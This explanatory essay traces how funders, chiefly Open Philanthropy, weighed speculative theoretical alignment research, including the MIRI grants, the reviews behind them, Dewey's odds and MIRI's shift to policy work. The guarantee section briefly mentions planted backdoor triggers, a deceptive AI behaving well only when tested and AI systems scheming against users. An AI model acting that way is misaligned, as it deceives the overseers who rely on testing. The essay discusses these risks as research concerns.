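# How funders have weighed speculative payoffs of theoretical alignment research

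## What alignment theory is and the arguments made for funding it

AI alignment is the technical problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much alignment research is experimental, which means researchers train or test existing models and measure how they behave. Alignment theorists instead work mainly with mathematics and conceptual analysis, often to study systems that nobody has built. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described the method in a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A theorist writes down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and asks whether a proposed way of supervising it would work in that model.

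Any benefit from theoretical alignment research is distant and may never come, so funders have had to rely more on arguments than on results. They have nevertheless spent increasing sums. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In 2026 the same grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $160 million to a new organisation, Resolution.

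### Four branches of the subject

Agent foundations is the study of how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI began this branch and named its own programme highly reliable agent design (HRAD). One of its problems is logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so the statement "the billionth decimal digit of pi is 7" must have probability 1 or 0. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly say one in ten. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a rule for assigning such probabilities, based on an analogy with a stock market. Each mathematical sentence corresponds to a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability is the price at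 which it will buy or sell. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, very roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can earn unlimited profits from those prices. A reasoner that went on pricing "this digit is 7" at 50 cents for successive digits would fail, because a trader could keep profiting by selling to it. The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), compares the result with an uncomputable ideal of inference and presents it as a first step, a long way from a usable algorithm.

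Learning theory studies what a system learns from its training. Suppose graders reward an AI assistant for honest answers to questions they can check. The rules "answer honestly" and "answer what the grader will believe" fit those rewards equally well, and they lead to different answers only on questions the graders cannot check. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda, calls whatever makes a model learn one such rule rather than another inductive biases. Its research questions are how the training procedure, architecture and data shape those biases, and whether theorists could forecast a harmful outcome early enough to intervene during training.

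Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, bears on scalable oversight, the methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge. Their analysis modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle problems in the class P. If it can check one unopposed argument, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If two AI systems debate optimally for a polynomial number of steps, it can settle problems in PSPACE, which are all those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

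A counting example shows why. Suppose one debater claims that exactly a million numbers in some enormous range have a certain property. The opponent asks for separate totals for the two halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half-totals is wrong too, and the opponent challenges that one. They keep halving the range this way until a single number remains, which the judge can check.

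The original proof required the honest debater to run an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a written specification. For the software in an insulin pump, the specification might state that the dose never exceeds a limit. A proof would cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to AI systems that act in the world. Its scheme has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which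 states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification relative to the model. For the pump, the world model would have to describe how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar.

### The funders

Private philanthropy supplied the early money, and governments came in later. After its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), and another $2.65 million over two years in 2019, according to a later Open Philanthropy page. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the 2026 award into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* puts the Alignment Project fund at £15 million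 and lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among its backers. Resolution, whose founders include the people who ran the fund, later put it at £30 million. The figure for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) comes from a wiki page, *Theoretical Foundations*, and is less reliable.

| Funder | Type | Years active | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic grantmaker | Since 2016 | $6.9 million to MIRI in the grants of 2016, 2017 and 2019; $160 million to Resolution |
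| Long-Term Future Fund | Pooled donor fund | Since 2017 | Small grants, many to individuals |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropic fund | Since 2019 | Rounds of grants, mainly to organisations |
| National Science Foundation and DARPA | US government agencies | Separate calls, no standing fund for theory | Varies by call |
| ARIA, through Safeguarded AI | UK public research agency | Since 2024 | £59 million |
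| UK AISI, through the Alignment Project | Government body with public and private partners | Since 2025 | £15 million at first, later £30 million |

### The conceptual-payoff argument

One argument for funding theory is that it removes confusion, and so improves all later work even if nobody ever applies a theorem. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that information theory became far more tractable once mathematicians had a formal concept of entropy, and suggests that formalizing intuitive ideas in AI security may help in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI compares working on advanced AI without understanding agency to trying to reach the Moon before anyone has invented calculus.

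People have meant different things by it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, a paper that the Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for, separated four cases for HRAD:

- Incidental utility: HRAD teaches something of use to AI safety, for example how a flawed decision procedure might make a system fail. This case involves no comparison with other research.
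- Deconfusion: researchers need clearer concepts of agency before they can align advanced AI, even if those concepts never become an exact theory.
- Precise specification: HRAD can yield a theory exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: HRAD can yield a theory exact enough to foresee roughly what any agent will do, including one that came out of opaque machine learning.

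The precise specification case requires the theory to fit at least one advanced system, while the prediction case requires it to fit all of them, which is far more demanding. Anyone who accepts the deconfusion, specification or prediction case also believes that alignment is impossible without HRAD, which would make HRAD a funder's top priority. The incidental utility case is much easier to defend, but a funder can accept it in full and still fund other work.

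Rice and Manheim also found the two sides arguing past each other. MIRI's researchers mostly made the deconfusion case, and none seemed to have made the prediction case, but critics often attacked exact theories. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that MIRI's theories could ever be precise enough to support further layers of reasoning. Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy officer who later put odds on HRAD's usefulness, thought that even a successful theory might require too much computation for any practical system. Neither objection defeats the deconfusion case, but there are others. Experimental work on machine learning also clears up confusion, and an imprecise theory leaves many doubtful steps between the research and a safer machine.

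The case for funding alignment theory would be weakened most if the people who build AI went a long time without using any of its concepts. Some of the evidence that this is happening comes from the theory's own advocates. Resolution wrote in its launch announcement that no existing nonprofit in alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. Open Philanthropy, however, credited MIRI with publicly sharpening the "value alignment problem" as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it. That was a real conceptual payoff, but it came more than a decade before MIRI turned to full-time technical research, so it is better evidence for careful conceptual writing than for the mathematics.

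### The guarantee argument

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find faults in a system but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could plant a trigger for harmful behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect, and a deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. They argue that if society demands the same assurance from advanced AI as from aircraft or nuclear plants, only theory can supply what testing cannot, in the form of proofs or bounds on how a future system will behave. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for engineering theory but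 weaker evidence for formal proof, since bridge engineers also rely on load tests and safety margins.

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification within a given world model. Some specifications, such as a dose limit, are easy to write down, but "Never cause a human to be harmed" needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues grant that neither is easy to supply. Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety. The argument would be much weaker if no real system came close to meeting the theorems' assumptions, or if systems that did still misbehaved.

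Some groups working on theoretical guarantees already aim for less than a full proof of safety. UK AISI works on asymptotic guarantees, which show that a training method reduces the rate of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training time, data and the like grow large enough. It expects these to form one part of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), alongside tests of behaviour and of the model's internals. Even a low error rate needs care, because standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, while a capable system might choose where they occur. Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can. A funder can expect this work to provide a better reason for confidence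 in a system's safety, but not proof that it is safe.

### The neglect argument and the portfolio

A grant makes more difference when nobody else would fund the work. Open Philanthropy reasoned in 2016 that MIRI's research was likely to draw less money from traditional sources than most other work Open Philanthropy could support. The Alignment Project likewise chose areas that its organisers think the AI safety community underrates.

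Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, makes a related argument that is more about ideas than money. Researchers studying future AI have to make assumptions about how closely it will resemble present systems. Those who expect a close resemblance tend to run experiments, while those who expect less resemblance have more reason to work from first principles. Since nobody knows which assumptions will hold, a line of research is useful if it covers reasonable ones that others leave out. Krakovna considered MIRI's work controversial but useful because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

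Both versions depend on first judging the quality of the research. Neglect makes research more valuable to fund only if the research is good, and other funders may have stayed away because they looked at it and were unimpressed. Krakovna's version requires this judgement through the word "reasonable", since any sufficiently odd set of assumptions is unique. The comparison with finance is also loose. An investor diversifies to avoid large swings in wealth, but a funder that wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe gains nothing from steadier results in themselves. It should spread its money only if extra spending on the leading approach has diminishing returns, or if a small grant elsewhere would teach it something. Neglect is also temporary. Now that governments and AI companies are in the field and it has received a $160 million grant, a funder in 2026 can rely on neglect as an argument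 much less than one in 2016 could.

### The option-value argument

The option-value argument is that a small grant now keeps an approach alive and may show whether it deserves more money. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI followed this pattern. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research, considered its own assessment uncertain, and gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year that would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap. It said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless there was a stronger case that the research was valuable.

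An invented example shows how this differs from a plain estimate of expected value. A research programme costs 10, returns 60 if its theory is right and nothing if it is wrong, and has a 10% chance of being right. A funder that pays for the whole programme at once can expect 0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4, and should decline. If a pilot costing 1 can first reveal whether the theory is right, the funder has a 90% chance of stopping there and a 10% chance of continuing, which would gain it 60 − 10 = 50 before subtracting the pilot's cost. The expected value rises to 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4, solely because the funder can stop if the theory is wrong.

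Few pilots are this informative. Suppose the pilot confirms a correct theory only with probability q and never confirms a wrong one. The plan is then worth 5q − 1, which is positive only when q exceeds 0.2. If the pilot also confirms a wrong theory one time in ten, the funder wastes 10 in 9% of cases. The plan's value falls to 5q − 1.9, and q must exceed 0.38 for it to be positive.

The option-value argument therefore fails for theory that gives no early signs of success, however large the eventual payoff. Work on debate has given some. Theorists replaced the unrealistic requirement in the first proof, and experiments with human debaters revealed another obstacle, the obfuscated argument, which is a false case so tangled that the honest side cannot find the flaw. An outsider can follow these developments and judge whether the work is making progress. Agent foundations is harder to judge from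 outside. Before Open Philanthropy's review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the review was a pilot with a low q, and the funder learned little from its verdict. The option is also worthless if advanced AI arrives before anyone can pay for the second stage.

### The automation argument

Resolution's founders answer the worry about time with a newer argument, that AI systems can now do much of the mathematics, so theory may be finished before it is needed. They cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and the recent use of AI to settle a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. They also argue that theory suits automation better than experiment alone does, because an automated laboratory can produce a lot of apparent progress, and researchers with both proofs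 and experiments have two different ways to catch false results.

Resolution's own announcement contains the main reservations about automation. Research takes judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and current models have less of this judgement than the best human researchers. Errors of judgement can be very hard to catch, and Resolution cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) on this point. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against their users.

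The argument would weaken if automated researchers kept succeeding at scored tasks but made little progress on others. Results so far are inconclusive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that researchers can measure with public benchmarks or automated audits. One of its stated limitations is that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, but no benchmark scores the choice of a good definition, which Resolution suspects is the hardest part of the field.

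## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy made four general-support grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totaling $14.6 million. It explained the smallest at length and the largest in a few sentences. The long explanation is unusually useful because Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the reviewers' verdicts, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, publicly answered the reviewers.

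MIRI was hard to assess because it worked outside academia, many of its problems belonged to no established subfield, and Open Philanthropy thought that few people clearly had the background to judge its results. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mostly wrote about the dangers of AI and co-hosted a conference. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to full-time research on agent foundations. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year.

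### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute if it funded one. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors. The others were Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two advisors reviewed each of the four papers that MIRI had written up, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its bearing on safe AI. At the end, Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

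The advisors knew the subject well, but they had a stake in a different approach. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning (MIRI 2016). Christiano's involvement partly offsets this possible bias, since he had worked with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic of the four about its research.

All five results belonged to HRAD. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with programs that reason about themselves. (HOL stands for higher-order logic, a language in which computers can check proofs.) Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will have to do the same for its successor, so the program needs to trust proofs written in its own logic. This is a problem because, by Gödel's theorems, a consistent logic of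 this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar worked around this by assuming that n extremely large sets exist. Each round of checking uses up one of these assumptions, so a system that starts with n can check a successor that has n − 1 left for checking the next version.

The other four results concerned logical uncertainty. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, explained how two of them fit together. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations between claims. If two claims exclude each other, their probabilities add to at most 1, even when nobody knows which is true. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner should consider a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3, although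 nobody has proved that the digits are evenly distributed.

Even the logical half of this is difficult for standard methods. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, contains infinitely many axioms of induction. Suppose a reasoner treats these as independent and gives each one a probability p below 1. The probability that the first k are all true is then p^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the reasoner gives arithmetic as a whole a probability of zero. It then cannot work out what follows if arithmetic is true, because a probability conditional on an event with probability zero is undefined. According to Soares, this defeats one natural way of applying Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable model of learning, to mathematics. "Inductive Coherence" avoids the problem.

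MIRI's researchers found that the simple ways of achieving logical consistency conflicted with the simple ways of learning patterns. Their attempts to combine the two led to logical induction, the scheme of prices and traders described in the previous section. MIRI thought logical induction was more impressive than its older work, but it received the least thorough review of the five. It was still unpublished, and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it.

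### The predictions and the verdict

Before the reviews went out, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, wrote to Soares to ask for the odds that reviewers would consider each paper good, bad or "meh". He said that having the answers beforehand might help Open Philanthropy interpret the results. Soares warned that he had not thought very hard about his numbers.

| Paper | Soares's odds for outside reviewers: good / "meh" / bad | What the outside reviewers thought |
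|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% / 65% / 25% | Admiring |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unimpressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 8% / 57% / 35% | Unimpressed, with doubts about a proof |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |

Soares correctly predicted the general mood of the reviews but was wrong on two points. He had written that serious technical flaws would surprise him, but one outside reviewer of the paper on delays found several problems in its proofs and could not establish that the results held. Soares granted that the argument was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The paper on reflection did far better than Soares had expected. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes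 an outside reviewer's estimate that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

Open Philanthropy's advisors were less enthusiastic about that paper, for reasons that had little to do with its quality. One thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research". This advisor expected advanced AI systems to rely mainly on heuristics and to use logic only where it helped, so Gödel's obstacle would hardly matter to such systems. The other advisor who reviewed the paper also doubted its relevance, but considered the work about as promising as other safety research proposals, most of which also depended on particular guesses about how AI would develop.

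Soares replied that heuristics do not solve the problem. If a heuristic approximates a method of reasoning that would fail, it will probably not work well either, so designers need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. This argument is fair for systems that people design step by step, but weaker for systems that learn to reason through training, which is the kind of advanced AI the advisors expected.

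From the reviews as a whole, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the judgement about potential "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if someone pursued them effectively. The advisors agreed much more firmly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

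Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's progress in the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might achieve in one to three years. Some of MIRI's supporters considered this unfair, because extending an established theory is easier than trying to state a new problem precisely for the first time. But the reviewers considered more than the number and difficulty of the theorems, and one objected to the definitions themselves. The guarantees in "Inductive Coherence" apply to what a reasoner believes after unlimited computation, whereas this reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably now. A system could satisfy the definition and still be certain of an unproved claim, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time.

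The same reviewer offered an example of better research. Q-learning, a common way of training systems by reward, makes them systematically overestimate how well things will turn out. Researchers had found a correction, double Q-learning, and shown that it improved performance in deep learning. Soares agreed that such research was worth doing, but thought that machine-learning researchers were well placed to do it, so MIRI would add less there. He was again arguing from neglect, based on what would go undone without MIRI, while the reviewer was judging which research was better.

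Eliezer Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect unenthusiastic reviews in an email written before the process began. He said that the methods people eventually use in safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He considered MIRI's difficult proofs a sign that it was still confused about a subject. If he was right, a panel that looks for technical difficulty will undervalue the best work.

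Yudkowsky may be right, but his account makes the research very hard for outsiders to test, because one would expect reviewers to be unimpressed whether the ideas were deep and simple or shallow. MIRI's forecasts have the same limitation.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway

After this verdict, Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff could see a case for any annual amount between zero and $1.5 million. They settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, because they felt this most accurately signalled that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet its full needs.

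Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own assessment of the work. MIRI had worked on alignment problems for many years when few others did, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about relevant topics the longest, was also the most favourable. If the reviewers had underrated the work, not funding it could have meant a large loss, since other funders were unlikely to step in.

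Open Philanthropy also hoped that the research would improve. Most of MIRI's researchers had joined fairly recently, and in May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda closer to current machine learning. Open Philanthropy thought it might rate this agenda more highly, although it suspected that MIRI had less of an advantage there.

Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI because it believed the grants would increase the number of researchers thinking carefully about AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from leading AI laboratories, where it guessed they would do more good. It valued MIRI's unusual pessimism about the likelihood of catastrophic accidents because it wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong.

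Part of the grant rewarded what MIRI had already done. The advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early writing on value alignment. MIRI had also helped start two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy thought the staff's time warranted a "participation grant", although this alone would not have justified the full amount.

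Much of this case would hold even if agent foundations turned out to be worthless, because the debt to MIRI for past writing and staff time doesn't depend on the theorems, nor does its record of getting other useful projects started. The $500,000 therefore doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's theory. Open Philanthropy said the amount was similar to what it expected to give strong academic researchers, but that MIRI's research alone was not as valuable as theirs.

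Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI could do harm. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. A grant might therefore bring some people into safety research and put others off, and nobody had measured either effect.

### Dewey's odds

Dewey published a personal assessment of HRAD in 2017, after further conversations with MIRI. He began with the best case he could make for the research. People may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes sufficiently capable, and small mistakes in its design could be catastrophic. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes, so they should develop that account first. Dewey accepted much of this argument, including that the existing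 formal theories were unsatisfying and that anyone without grounds for confidence in an advanced system should be very worried, but he doubted whether HRAD would supply those grounds.

Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. HRAD aims to describe some aspect of reasoning with a complete set of axioms, and he had found no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI, an idealised agent built on Solomonoff induction, was a useful source of inspiration. He thought HRAD might inspire people in the same way, but considered this a much weaker case for it than the one MIRI made.

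He put the chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned systems, if they had done relatively little other alignment research, at about 20%. His estimate had been higher before he took account of how few AI researchers supported the work. He considered whether they might be overlooking HRAD because of social dynamics and poor communication. He blamed these for the fact that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he was fairly sure was an important advance in philosophy. He thought this explanation unlikely for HRAD, because AI researchers had shown much more interest in other problems that MIRI had raised, such as how to build a system that accepts correction.

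He lowered the figure again, to about 10%, when he compared HRAD with other alignment research. He favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, an approach that drew heavily on Christiano's writing. If that worked, HRAD would have little to add. He thought there was about a 75% chance that alternatives of this kind were more promising than HRAD, and he treated the resulting 10% as the figure that mattered for funding.

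Dewey did not give a formula for this last step. If he had read the 75% as the chance that the alternatives would make HRAD unnecessary, and treated it as independent of the 20%, he would have got 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. His figure may be higher because he gave weight to the views of MIRI's researchers, who were much more optimistic than he was. He respected their judgement and thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth as low as 1%. All these numbers were rough personal guesses. Dewey warned that some of his assessment was very likely mistaken, and Soares and several of Dewey's colleagues disputed parts of it.

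A 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe could justify a very large grant, so the recommendation depended on what else the money would achieve. AI researchers and funders were much more likely to ignore HRAD than other alignment research, which counted in MIRI's favour. MIRI could also expand with more money alone, whereas other technical safety grants also took a lot of staff time.

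HRAD's weak field-building value counted against funding it, even though its neglect by other funders counted in favor. Dewey expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD was a poor way to recruit such people because it had attracted so little interest among AI researchers. That lack of interest was also part of the reason the work lacked other funders.

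As a compromise, Dewey favoured continuing HRAD research at roughly its existing scale. He wanted enough work to show whether it could apply to advanced AI, and enough exposure for other researchers to become advocates if it merited their support. He was excited to support some HRAD research but ambivalent about paying MIRI to do more of it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had counted MIRI's contribution to the supply of researchers in its favour. Dewey did not dispute that contribution, but he was comparing MIRI with other grants that would recruit more people.

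### Soares's reply

Soares thought Dewey's summary of the case for HRAD was decent, but corrected its account of failure. He worried about early design choices that look minor but are very hard to undo later, and did not expect an advanced system to need code that was literally free of bugs or proved safe. He gave the example of the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. That choice was still a major source of security holes decades later.

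He also expected most failures to be undramatic. A careful team would probably find that its system did not work, or that it was plainly misaligned and they could not work out how to fix it in a reasonable time. HRAD was supposed to make the second outcome less likely.

Soares compared the usefulness of a theory of logical uncertainty with that of probability theory. Engineers rarely compute exact Bayesian answers, but Bayesian reasoning helps them choose methods and understand why those methods work. He thought AIXI had influenced practice so little partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. On this view, Dewey was looking for the wrong kind of success when he searched for an axiomatic theory that had repaired a real system.

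Soares had identified the deeper disagreement a year earlier, in his comments on the reviews. He thought it would be very hard to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first, and was more hopeful about this than Open Philanthropy's advisors. Both beliefs matter to the case for HRAD. If the advisors were right that the kind of AI was more or less settled, a theory suited to another kind would not help, even if people badly needed a theory.

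### Logical induction and the grant of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which raised its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy had not expected to increase the funding so soon. It attributed the decision largely to one machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was endorsed by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of this standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

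After the review, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, based on the balance of its advisors' opinions. But it had become more confident in a weaker claim, that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Together with the earlier case for MIRI, this was enough to support a larger grant.

Soares's forecasts help explain how one warm review could outweigh several cool ones. Praise is much more informative than indifference when most reviewers dislike even good work. Soares believed that "Inductive Coherence" was a step forward, but gave it a 20% chance of a "good" verdict from an outside reviewer. If reviewers would also call a worthless paper good 10% of the time, someone who gave the paper a 50% chance of mattering should lower that only to 47% after an unfavourable review (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9)), but raise it to 67% after a favourable one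 (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1)).

This calculation assumes that the funder chose the reviewer without knowing what they would think. If the funder keeps asking reviewers until one is enthusiastic, that enthusiasm is weaker evidence. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of liking a worthless result, the chance that at least one likes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Open Philanthropy did not state how many people it had consulted, and it published neither the review nor the reviewer's name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the review should have changed its view.

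The other reason, unrelated to MIRI's research, was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety by late 2017, so a large grant to MIRI would stand out less. In 2016 it had feared that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, particularly because it had made few others in the field, and that fear had evidently helped limit the first grant.

Open Philanthropy gave the money as general support, which MIRI could use for more than the kind of work that had earned the praise. Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI moved its main effort to a new set of alignment projects that involved much more engineering, while continuing its work on agent foundations. In effect, Open Philanthropy treated a theoretical result as evidence of the group's ability and let the group decide what to do next.

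### The committee grants of 2019 and 2020

In 2019, Open Philanthropy began setting the size of its grants to MIRI by averaging the votes of a small group of its staff and trusted outside advisors. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how members read material from several organisations, met to discuss them, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget. They could also vote to save some of it for later.

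| Grant | Amount | Period | Who set the amount | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Programme staff | A long account of the review and its verdict |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Programme staff | One outstanding researcher's review; less worry about endorsement |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Committee | Much the same pros and cons as before |
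| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee | Much the same pros and cons as before |

The 2019 grant supplemented the three-year award of 2017, and its total includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. The 2020 grant is sometimes listed as $6.2 million, which is only the share paid by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) gives the exact figure as $6,243,750. The remaining $1.46 million was to come from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) later added that Open Philanthropy had dropped the partnership and that other funders had covered Delo's share.

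MIRI expected the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money to provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy, previously a cautious minority donor, had become the source of most of MIRI's income. The predicted budgets must have averaged about $7.3 million a year, more than three times what MIRI was spending in 2016.

Open Philanthropy published no new evidence about the research alongside this growth. The committee may have had good reasons, but an average of votes does not show them. A member who thought agent foundations brilliant and a member who cared only about MIRI's influence on young researchers could have voted for the same sum. Averaging also tends to protect a divisive organisation. If half the members would give it nothing and half would give it $8 million, it receives $4 million, which no member thinks is the right amount.

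In 2016 Open Philanthropy wanted a stronger case before it would keep renewing its support for MIRI. The favourable review of logical induction may have supplied that case, although Open Philanthropy was still sceptical when it received the review. By 2019 the two or three years it had allowed had passed, and it was preparing to give more while describing the pros and cons much as before. The public record after 2017 contains no test that MIRI could have failed.

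### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2024). Its largest grant covered those years. In 2023, MIRI began to move towards public communication and AI governance research.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He added that the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would therefore now press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and explain its views to a wide audience. It would continue some research, including technical alignment work, at a lower priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also expressed less hope that alignment research would succeed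 in time and relatively more hope for agreements between governments.

This outcome only partly supports the 2016 reviewers. They had thought agent foundations especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and MIRI also came to believe that there was not enough time. But Bourgon was pessimistic about the whole alignment field, including the machine-learning approaches the reviewers preferred, and he did not say that agent foundations had asked the wrong questions. MIRI's change is stronger evidence against Soares's hope that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first, because an organisation that still expected to redirect AI development through theory would have had less reason to ask governments to stop it.

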